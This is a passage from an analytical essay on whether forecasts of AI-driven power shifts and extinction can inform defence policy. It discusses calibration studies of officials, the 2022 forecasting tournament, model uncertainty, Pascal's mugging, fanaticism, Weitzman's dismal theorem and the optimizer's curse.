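Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone involved in policy already makes forecasts, usually in vaguer language. An official who calls a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" is making a claim about its probability, and listeners interpret such words very differently. If two people use numbers, they can at least see how far apart they are and how much each would change their mind after, say, an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

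They also point to unusual events that forecasters have predicted well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. These forecasts were more useful than the commentary of the time, some of which ruled out an invasion. But this is one success, on a question with a short deadline and visible troop movements. A question about a decisive lead in AI might have neither a short deadline nor such visible signs.

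*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities taken from expert judgment. It compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where engineers also had no large statistical trials. When doing nothing is one of the options, risk managers can't avoid the choice by declining to estimate. The paper is right that the choice can't be avoided, but this doesn't make any particular estimate better.

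Unreliable risk estimates also weaken arguments against restricting AI, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high, which seems a fair requirement.

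Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This gives little reason to reject a proposal to build better-hidden missile launchers, because building them would restrict hardly anyone.

A second commenter raised a problem that may matter more for policy than any of these. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human responses, so it gives a clear baseline for measuring the benefit of deflecting an asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecast of 5% might or might not already account for most of the precautions a government is considering. The break-even calculation requires an estimate of how much a measure changes the risk, which a single forecast doesn't provide, however accurate it is.

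### Power shifts are easier to study than extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for shifts in the balance of power than for human extinction, because such shifts have happened many times and extinction never has. How much weaker depends on the size of the shift.

Temporary military advantages have many precedents. A historian could list new weapons, record how long each gave its first user an advantage, and get a usable base rate. Regional dominance has fewer precedents, but enough to compare. The disarming of an established nuclear power has only near misses, such as the brief American advantage in the 1950s and the US Navy's later success in tracking Soviet submarines. Lasting global dominance has no precedents, so the objection applies to it almost in full. Yet that outcome can account for most of the expected loss, as it did in one version of the graded example.

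Theory and measurement can help with parts of the problem. Engineers can calculate whether a warhead of a given accuracy and power would destroy a silo, much as astronomers can calculate the effects of an asteroid impact. They can also measure how often a radar satellite detects a submarine's wake. But they can't calculate how quickly Russia would respond or whether a president would trust the system.

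Forecasters can also build a track record by predicting intermediate steps, such as the price of an interceptor in 2030 or the gap in months between the best American and Chinese AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's measurable effects, including military spending on it.

The baseline problem is no easier, though, because anyone forecasting that AI will expose a rival's submarines has to assume something about what the rival does in the meantime. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give 2% and 20% because one expects new decoys and the other doesn't. An organiser could deal with this by asking for separate forecasts with and without the decoys, which would also show how much the forecasters expect the decoys to help.

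### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their argument without withdrawing it. Public attention to extinction estimates rose sharply in September 2026. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction. They write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also stress that they support quantitative forecasting in general, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI. In *At a glance*, they still list the original among their foundational essays.

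Their follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), accepts expected-value calculations about biological threats and credits them with revealing how badly governments have prepared for pandemics, but rejects the same method for AI extinction. By the tests in the 2024 essay, shifts in the global balance of power belong somewhere between these two cases.

The pair's other recent work makes judgments about power, mostly without numbers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) avoids assigning probabilities to its expectations and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) says that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. If that remains true, a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely.

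In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends his general view of AI "unless and until" there is a break in the trend. His example of a break is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and he thinks people should take it seriously. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect this same process to make a short lead decisive. A defence ministry still has to decide how much to spend on that possibility, and Narayanan's caveat doesn't help it choose between a probability of 1% and one of 30%.

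### The record of security officials

The best evidence on how well officials judge uncertainty comes from Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials studying at four defence colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgments of how likely statements were to be true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

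The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave 10% were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

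Friedman also found a bias towards believing whatever the question suggested. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%. An official asked "Could China gain a decisive lead in AI?" may therefore give too high a figure because of the wording. Asking the official to divide 100% among several outcomes would help. Friedman gives the example of Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, which American analysts wrongly took to be for enriching uranium. Asking about centrifuges, rockets and other uses together might have produced a better answer.

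Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274. That is an impressive gain for so little reading, but the average was still worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about present facts, and an intelligence agency would spend much longer on a real assessment. Friedman summarises older studies of such assessments, whose results conflict. A set of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East was underconfident. A set of 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, a subject closer to the balance of power, was quite overconfident at first and then improved. So careful procedures and experience may correct much of the bias, although 199 judgments is a small sample.

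Friedman advises treating "unlikely" as closer to 40% than to 10%. This suits the kinds of statement he tested but would badly distort estimates of rare threats. The three largest shifts in the graded example had probabilities of 0.3% to 4.5%. Raising each to 40% would make them add up to 120%, which is impossible because at most one can be the highest grade a rival reaches. The study gives good reason to distrust an official who says 0%, but it can't show whether 0.3% should be 3% or 0.03%.

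### How the 2022 AI forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament tested forecasters who had much more time. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI, and both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

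| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but how much credit they deserve depends on whether these count as four separate results or one. Suppose an official treats each group as a single forecaster and starts with equal trust in both. If the results were independent, the official could multiply the four ratios between the groups' probabilities, giving odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four reflect the same surprise about language models, the odds are more like 2.5 to 1. The second figure seems much closer to the truth, because one general improvement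 in the models would raise all these scores.

Across the 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that continued the existing trend. But the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding which camp to believe about catastrophe. The results narrow the gap between the camps in only one respect. Forecasters who expected slow progress in 2022 have been wrong about the pace, so any low estimate of the chance of a power shift that depended on slow progress should go up. An estimate that was low because submarines are hard to find needn't change much.

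### When the argument itself may be wrong

No track record can test a probability of one in a million. Someone who gives such a figure is relying on an argument, so the sensible thing to check is the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is itself wrong. If X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't, then

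P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose an argument implies that a disarming strike has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the strike has a 1% chance. These numbers are again invented. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original figure. Practically all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so an analyst who spent another year refining the one-in-a-million estimate would be wasting the time.

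In the most extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of the Large Hadron Collider creating a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists may have excellent reasons to consider the collider safe, but people make mistakes far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

How often do arguments fail? Ord and colleagues look for a minimum in the retraction of scientific papers. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error should be higher. They divide the possible failures into three kinds:

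- The theory is inadequate, as Newton's mechanics is for electrons.
- The model applies a good theory badly, for instance by leaving out something important.
- The calculation contains a slip, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculation is correct. For AI and nuclear forces, the model is the weakest of the three. Multiplying the probabilities of six steps is easy, but the analyst may have left out a route to the outcome or wrongly assumed that the steps are independent.

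The correction matters less when the starting figure is larger. The six-step calculation gave 0.8% with independent steps and 7.9% when rapid AI progress affected all of them. An analyst who prefers the independent version but gives the other a 10% chance of being right should estimate about 1.5%. That is nearly double the original, but far short of a hundredfold increase. The correction lowers high estimates. For example, an argument might imply a 90% chance that AI will end nuclear deterrence. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the probability would then be 5%, the overall estimate falls to 73%.

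Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their models, but note that no model can supply the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is, so the result must be partly a guess. In the example, lowering the guess for the chance of a successful strike given a flawed argument from 1% to one in ten thousand cuts the total from one in ten thousand to two in a million. The formula is much better at showing that someone's tiny probability is overconfident than at producing a replacement.

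A second, independent argument is more useful than a better guess. If another argument also implies one in a million and also has a 1% chance of being flawed, both fail only once in ten thousand times. If the risk is 1% when both fail, the total falls back to about two in a million. But truly independent arguments are hard to find. "The oceans are opaque" and "mobile launchers can hide" are both reasons to trust deterrence, but if both assume that sensors will improve slowly, rapid AI progress could make both fail at once.

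### A probability and the confidence behind it

Two advisers might both put the chance of an event at 5%, one after studying decades of submarine patrols and the other after an afternoon's thought. Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. They divide confidence into the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the first two and think forecasts of human extinction from AI do badly on both.

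*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to quantify part of this distinction. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces you have seen. But you can be sure of only one star in six, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and seeing more faces would shrink it.

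Lohn would ask experts to divide 100% among three options: a catastrophe will happen, it won't, or they don't know. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has strong views on the evidence, while one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% knows almost nothing. Both answers can be converted to the same 25% probability, because the first two numbers are in the same ratio.

A policymaker would want to know how well informed the expert behind a 25% estimate was, but Lohn's method doesn't include a way to act on that information. If the loss is 100 units, the well-informed expert's answer gives an expected loss of 25. The other expert's answer, read as a range, gives an expected loss anywhere from 0.1 to 99.7, which would justify almost any budget.

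Both kinds of 5% give the same expected loss, so confidence matters only if the government can learn more before it commits itself. The earlier measure costs 0.5 units and halves a threat with a loss of 100, so it breaks even at a probability of 1%. If that probability is well established, further study is pointless. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the threat's probability is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is still 1%, so buying the measure immediately still breaks even. But if a test could first reveal which possibility is true, the government would buy the measure only in the dangerous case, where it gains 4.5 units. The test would therefore be worth up to 0.45 units, almost as much as the measure costs. It would be worth nothing if the results arrived too late to act on.

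## How much a tiny probability may count

When better evidence would come too late, a government has to act on the estimate it has. Multiplying a small probability by a very large loss can give an answer that looks absurd. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the seventeenth century, mostly with examples about gods, devils and muggers. Their arguments matter much more to an official who wants to spend heavily against a one-in-a-billion danger than to one who faces a one-in-a-hundred danger.

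### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that someone who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. A believer gives up only finite goods, while heaven would be infinitely good. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so it doesn't matter how unlikely heaven is. The usual objection is that there may be other gods, some of whom punish people for worshipping the wrong one. The calculation then has infinities on both sides and gives no answer.

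Pascal's mugging is a version without infinities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that doubts about infinite values don't help him, because everything in the story is finite.

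Pascal has a better reply early in the dialogue. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of keeping a promise, and the mugger responds by offering 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal says he would rate his chance of receiving that much far lower. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, the expected value never becomes large. The mugger avoids this by asking how likely he is to be able to keep any promise at all, and names the amount only after Pascal has answered. Pascal should have refused to give a single probability covering all possible promises.

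He could also have adapted the objection about other gods. Perhaps some other stranger would reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet, in which case the two tiny chances cancel out. This reply works well in the alley, where there is no evidence for either possibility. It is weaker for a country that sees a rival launching interceptors, which is evidence of a danger but not of an equally large benefit from ignoring it.

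*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint. He relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. His argument requires no magic, so it is closer to the ones governments hear.

### The devil's trades

Pascal's behaviour in the alley illustrates fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good, and that any sure harm is better than some tiny chance of a large enough harm. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this view is harder to reject than it seems.

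In one example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems an excellent trade. He then offers a ticket for a hundred years, with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working, and keeps offering trades on the same terms.

| Trades accepted | Prize (happy years) | Chance of receiving it |
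|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Someone who starts with a guaranteed year and accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night.

Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse a trade somewhere, and so hold that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a tiny cut in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity. The only other way out is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person could then prefer each ticket to the one before it without preferring the last ticket to the first. But such preferences can form a cycle, and a trader could charge the person for every step around it.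 So a theory must be fanatical (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"), timid or non-transitive.

The same paradox arises for harms. Suppose a government must choose between a one-year war for certain and a 99.9% chance of a ten-year war, with peace otherwise. The one-year war seems clearly better. A 99.9% chance of a ten-year war seems better, in turn, than a 99.8% chance of a hundred-year war. If the government follows this reasoning for 10,000 steps, it will accept a one-year war for certain to avoid a 0.005% chance of an unimaginably long one. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend here, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they accumulate.

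### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Most people who accept fanaticism do so reluctantly, because they accept expected value theory. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues for it without assuming that theory. Its main example is a choice between two charities to which someone could give $2,000. One would certainly save a life by distributing bednets. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he thinks people should distrust such intuitions.

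His evidence comes from psychology. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that it is correct to bet a life on one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. Two of the three mistakes also concern risks of 1%, which are not very small.

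Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern consistency. One, which Beckstead and Thomas also make, involves events that nobody can affect. Suppose a government can choose a 50% chance of saving a million people or a 0.05% chance of saving 1,000. The first option is obviously better. Suppose also that 1,000 people in a distant galaxy will survive in exactly those cases in which the first option would succeed. Counting everyone, the government is choosing between a 50% chance of 1,001,000 survivors and a 50.05% chance of 1,000. If the galaxy is irrelevant, the first option must still be better. But like the devil's trades, it now offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. A timid government must refuse some trade of this form, so its choice would have to depend on the galaxy. In Wilkinson's version, today's decisions could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

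He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes ignore what they already know about their own future judgments. They can know that learning some remote historical fact would lead them to prefer the long shot, whatever the fact is, and still not prefer it now.

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, replies that these principles also cause trouble for fanatics. In his example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. If distant events don't matter, W on Earth plus W in another galaxy must therefore be better than X on Earth plus Y in the other galaxy.

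Russell then links the lotteries through a second coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W, so a combination that was supposed to be worse is identical.

The defender of fanaticism can avoid the problem by saying that distant events are irrelevant only when a lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. With that restriction the argument for fanaticism works again, as the online guide *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains, but the restriction needs to be justified. Russell finds a similar pattern in Wilkinson's argument about learning more. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is very strange. So neither an official who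 cites expected value to defend a one-in-a-billion programme nor one who rejects the programme can claim that logic compels everyone to agree.

### Caps, thresholds and gaps

One way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad anything can be, which economists call bounded utility. If the worst possible loss is 1,000 units, a one-in-a-billion threat can never have an expected loss above a millionth of a unit, however much harm is threatened. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who maximises expected value can avoid fanaticism only by setting such a limit.

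The cap gives bad results near its limit. Suppose a government scores a war that kills 100 million people at 990 units and a war that kills a billion at 999. It would prefer a 50% chance of the larger war (an expected loss of 499.5) to a 51% chance of the smaller one (504.9). These scores are invented, but any cap produces some choice like this, in which a small cut in probability outweighs a huge number of additional victims. Ordinary caution doesn't help, because risk aversion means being willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, which pushes a government further towards fanaticism about harms.

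Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends a version of it, named it "Nicolausian discounting". *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes the temptation to treat a chance of around 10⁻²⁰ as zero, however serious the consequences. Officials do something similar when they call a scenario too remote to plan for.

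Ignoring every risk below a fixed probability is a problem because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a government ignores anything below one in 10,000 and faces a 1% chance of attack over the next ten years. The chance of an attack on any particular day is less than one in 300,000. If planners consider each day separately, they will ignore all of them and leave the country undefended against a danger they would have taken seriously over the whole decade. The government could also dismiss 1,000 unrelated threats of one in 100,000 each and overlook a combined risk of about 1%.

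Beckstead and Thomas fix part of this with "tail discounting". The government ranks all the outcomes from best to worst and gives almost no weight to a small slice at each end, instead of ignoring each unlikely outcome individually. Splitting an attack into days then no longer matters. However, the government will be indifferent to almost anything within the bottom slice, and the width of the slice is arbitrary.

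Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, identifies a more practical problem. Most real choices involve small changes to middling probabilities. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, and one vote raises it very slightly. A defence programme might cut the chance that a rival gains a clear lead from 20% to 19.9999%. Neither of those two probabilities is small, so a rule about small probabilities doesn't apply. But if the loss is large enough, the government will still pay almost anything for a one-in-a-million improvement.

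A government could fix this by also ignoring small changes in probability, but it would then reject 1,000 measures that each cut the probability of a threat by 0.001 percentage points, even though together they would cut it by one percentage point.

Tarsney proves more generally that no rule can reject every fanatical choice of this kind if it also satisfies three modest conditions: preferences are never circular, the rule respects a minimal dominance principle, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should accept incomplete preferences, which would let them say that a sure good and a long shot can't be ranked. This is different from saying that they are equally good. If two defence budgets were equally good, adding $1 million of benefit to one would make it the better choice, but it might not if the two can't be ranked.

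This seems the most honest response to the paradox, but it has a drawback too. A minister has to sign one budget or the other, and incomplete preferences don't determine which one.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the problem in the devil's trades, where somebody chooses the numbers, can also arise from ordinary statistics. His result, known as the dismal theorem, appears in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

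The theorem depends on how fast probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. Suppose a loss of 100 units has a probability of 1%, a loss of 1,000 has 0.01%, and a loss of 10,000 has 0.0001%. These contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01 units to the expected loss, and even if this pattern continues forever, the total is only about 1.11. But if each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, every step adds another unit and the total has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall more slowly than an exponential curve.

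Weitzman argued that limited knowledge should raise the probability assigned to extreme outcomes. Past experience gives some idea of how widely outcomes vary, but it includes few or no extreme events, so the true spread could be much larger than the record suggests. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, the chance of eventual warming above 10°C was about 5%, and above 20°C about 1%. He based these figures on 22 published studies and a rough allowance for extra feedbacks.

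Weitzman combined such a tail with the standard assumption that each further loss of consumption (what people have to live on) hurts more as people get poorer, without limit. The expected loss is then infinite. To get a usable answer, an analyst has to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as safety regulators put a value on saving a life. Weitzman thought the recommended policy would depend heavily on that value.

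William Nordhaus, another economist, first objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sets out how much the theorem requires. In his simplified version, consumption is c, and its probability density near zero is proportional to cᵏ. A low k means a fat tail, with more probability close to total ruin. A second number, α, measures how steeply welfare falls as consumption shrinks. The expected loss is finite only if

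k − α + 2 > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1 and the expected loss is finite. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5 and the expected loss is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if it is fat relative to people's aversion to ruin, and a modest change in α or k can switch the result between finite and infinite.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He thinks physical evidence can limit the worst cases too, and uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue for an upper bound of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The theorem also doesn't include policy. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, they wouldn't affect how much to spend on stopping the others,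 however much they added to the expected loss. The break-even calculation uses the cut in probability, not the probability itself, for the same reason.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers the earlier version of these objections. He says he is much more committed to the basic idea than to the mathematics. He argues that even with an upper bound on warming, the loss would be limited only by something like the value of civilisation. This is a fair reply, because a finite loss can still be large enough to dominate a calculation, as the invented 100,000-unit loss did at the start of this discussion.

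Later evidence is mixed. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions in three widely used climate-economy models. Two of the models didn't support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future.

For shifts in power, the most useful part of this dispute is a test that Nordhaus describes for building codes. An engineer might plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The engineer then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance levels off, including rarer earthquakes barely changes the answer. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the answer depends on events nobody knows anything about.

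An official can do the same with the graded table of losses from a rival's AI lead. Counting only grades with a probability of at least 1% gives an expected loss of 1.07 units. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1% adds lasting global dominance and raises the total only to 1.37. If a colleague then adds a grade in which the loss includes every future generation, with a probability of 0.001% and a loss of 10 million units, the total jumps to about 101 units, and nearly 99% of it comes from the new grade.

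### Why the largest estimates are usually too high

An estimate that is far larger than the others on a list is suspect for a more mundane reason. Every estimate contains some error, and the estimates at the top of a ranking are disproportionately those that are too high. Choosing the highest one therefore leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

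A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine of them contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by almost 20, and the highest is 60. The tenth is labeled 50, accurate to within one coin. Someone who trusts the labels would take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins, fewer than the tenth box holds.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows how far the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average. With three equally good options, the shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, it is still 0.54, not the 0.22 that the original paper gave because of a mistake in its simulation. With 30 equally good options, the shortfall is around two standard deviations. A defence ministry that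 ranks 30 threats by expected loss should therefore expect to have overrated its top threat, and more so if some estimates are much less reliable than others.

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this for charities. Half of the 30 projects had errors four times as large as the rest, though they were no better on average. Picking the highest estimate selected one of these speculative projects 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice.

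Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a guess about how good such options generally are before looking at the particular case:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess

w = 1 / (1 + (error spread / prior spread)²)

The prior spread is how much the true values of such options differ from one another, and the error spread is how far the estimates typically are from those values. If the prior spread is 1 and the error spread is 3, then w = 1²/(1² + 3²) = 0.1, so the estimate gets 10% of the weight and the prior guess gets 90%.

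Suppose defence measures of a certain kind usually avoid about 1 unit of loss, and an analyst estimates that a new one would avoid 8. With those spreads, the estimate gets a weight of 10%, so the adjusted value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.7 units. If the measure costs 2 units, that is far less than the estimated value but slightly more than the adjusted one, so it would not be worth buying. If further study reduced the error spread to 1 and the estimate stayed at 8, the weight would rise to 50% and the adjusted value to 4.5, so the measure would be worth buying.

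The formula also gives another answer to the mugger, because it can make bigger promises count for less. If the prior guess is zero with a spread of 1, and the error in a claim is typically as large as the claim itself, then a claim of 3 units is worth 0.3 after adjustment, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

However, this result depends on the prior having a thin tail. The formula assumes normal distributions (bell curves), in which enormous true values are practically impossible. If the real distribution has a fat tail, as Weitzman believed for climate damage, some enormous estimates will be correct and the adjustment should be milder. The right size of the adjustment therefore depends on the shape of a distribution that nobody has observed.

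Titotal also notes that nobody sees the true values, so both spreads are partly guesses, and that errors shared by several estimates weaken the curse. The 10% weight is therefore only an illustration for AI and the balance of power. The direction of the adjustment is easier to defend, because if someone has searched through many possible catastrophes and presents the one with the largest expected loss, the true figure is probably lower.

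### Where real threats fall

None of this is a reason to ignore a 1% threat. In Nordhaus's example, earthquake planning starts at a 1% yearly chance. A country that faces a hundred independent threats of 1% each should expect about one of them to happen, and has a 63% chance of suffering at least one. People routinely make sacrifices to avoid risks this small. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because there is a small chance that she has COVID-19 and could infect her grandfather. Her decision is sensible even though she probably would not have infected him.

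The rival theories hardly disagree about such cases either. If a threat has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, a fanatic would buy the earlier measure that halves that chance. So would someone who caps losses at 1,000 units and values smaller ones normally, or someone who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000. They could still disagree about whether the 2% is accurate, but that dispute is about evidence and doesn't involve the devil's trades.

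It can be ordinary to act on much smaller probabilities too, if the precaution takes little effort or money or the risk recurs. A seatbelt is very unlikely to save someone's life on a single journey, but people make thousands of journeys. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. In defence, routine checks on a warning system resemble wearing a seatbelt, while a single huge programme with a one-in-a-million chance of success does not.

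The paradoxes start to matter when the probability, or the change that a measure makes to it, is tiny. The devil's trades show that there is no exact boundary, but the signs are recognisable. At one in a billion, no track record could support the estimate, and the chance that the argument behind it is wrong is far larger than the estimate. The expected value then depends almost entirely on a made-up number.

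Tiny probabilities also matter when the stakes include the whole long-term future, because the potential loss can then grow almost without limit. Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that a future interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. On that scale, practically any measure with a positive effect does more expected good than every ordinary use of the same money. The same reasoning can be applied to lasting global dominance, since a regime that never ended could harm everyone who would ever live under it.

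Future people may well matter as much as present ones, and these paradoxes don't show otherwise. But a government can check whether its decision depends on counting people in the distant future by doing the calculation twice, once with them and once with only the people alive today and their children. If better-hidden missile launchers are worth building in both calculations, the government can build them without taking a position on fanaticism. If a programme is worthwhile only when the calculation includes trillions of future lives, its supporters should say so and defend the assumption.

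## What the response itself can cause

Better-hidden missile launchers are easy to justify, partly because a rival has little reason to fear them. A crash programme to build AGI first is harder to justify, because it might prevent one unlikely disaster but help to cause another. A calculation that counts only the disaster it might prevent will almost always favour going ahead.

### Two disasters in one sum

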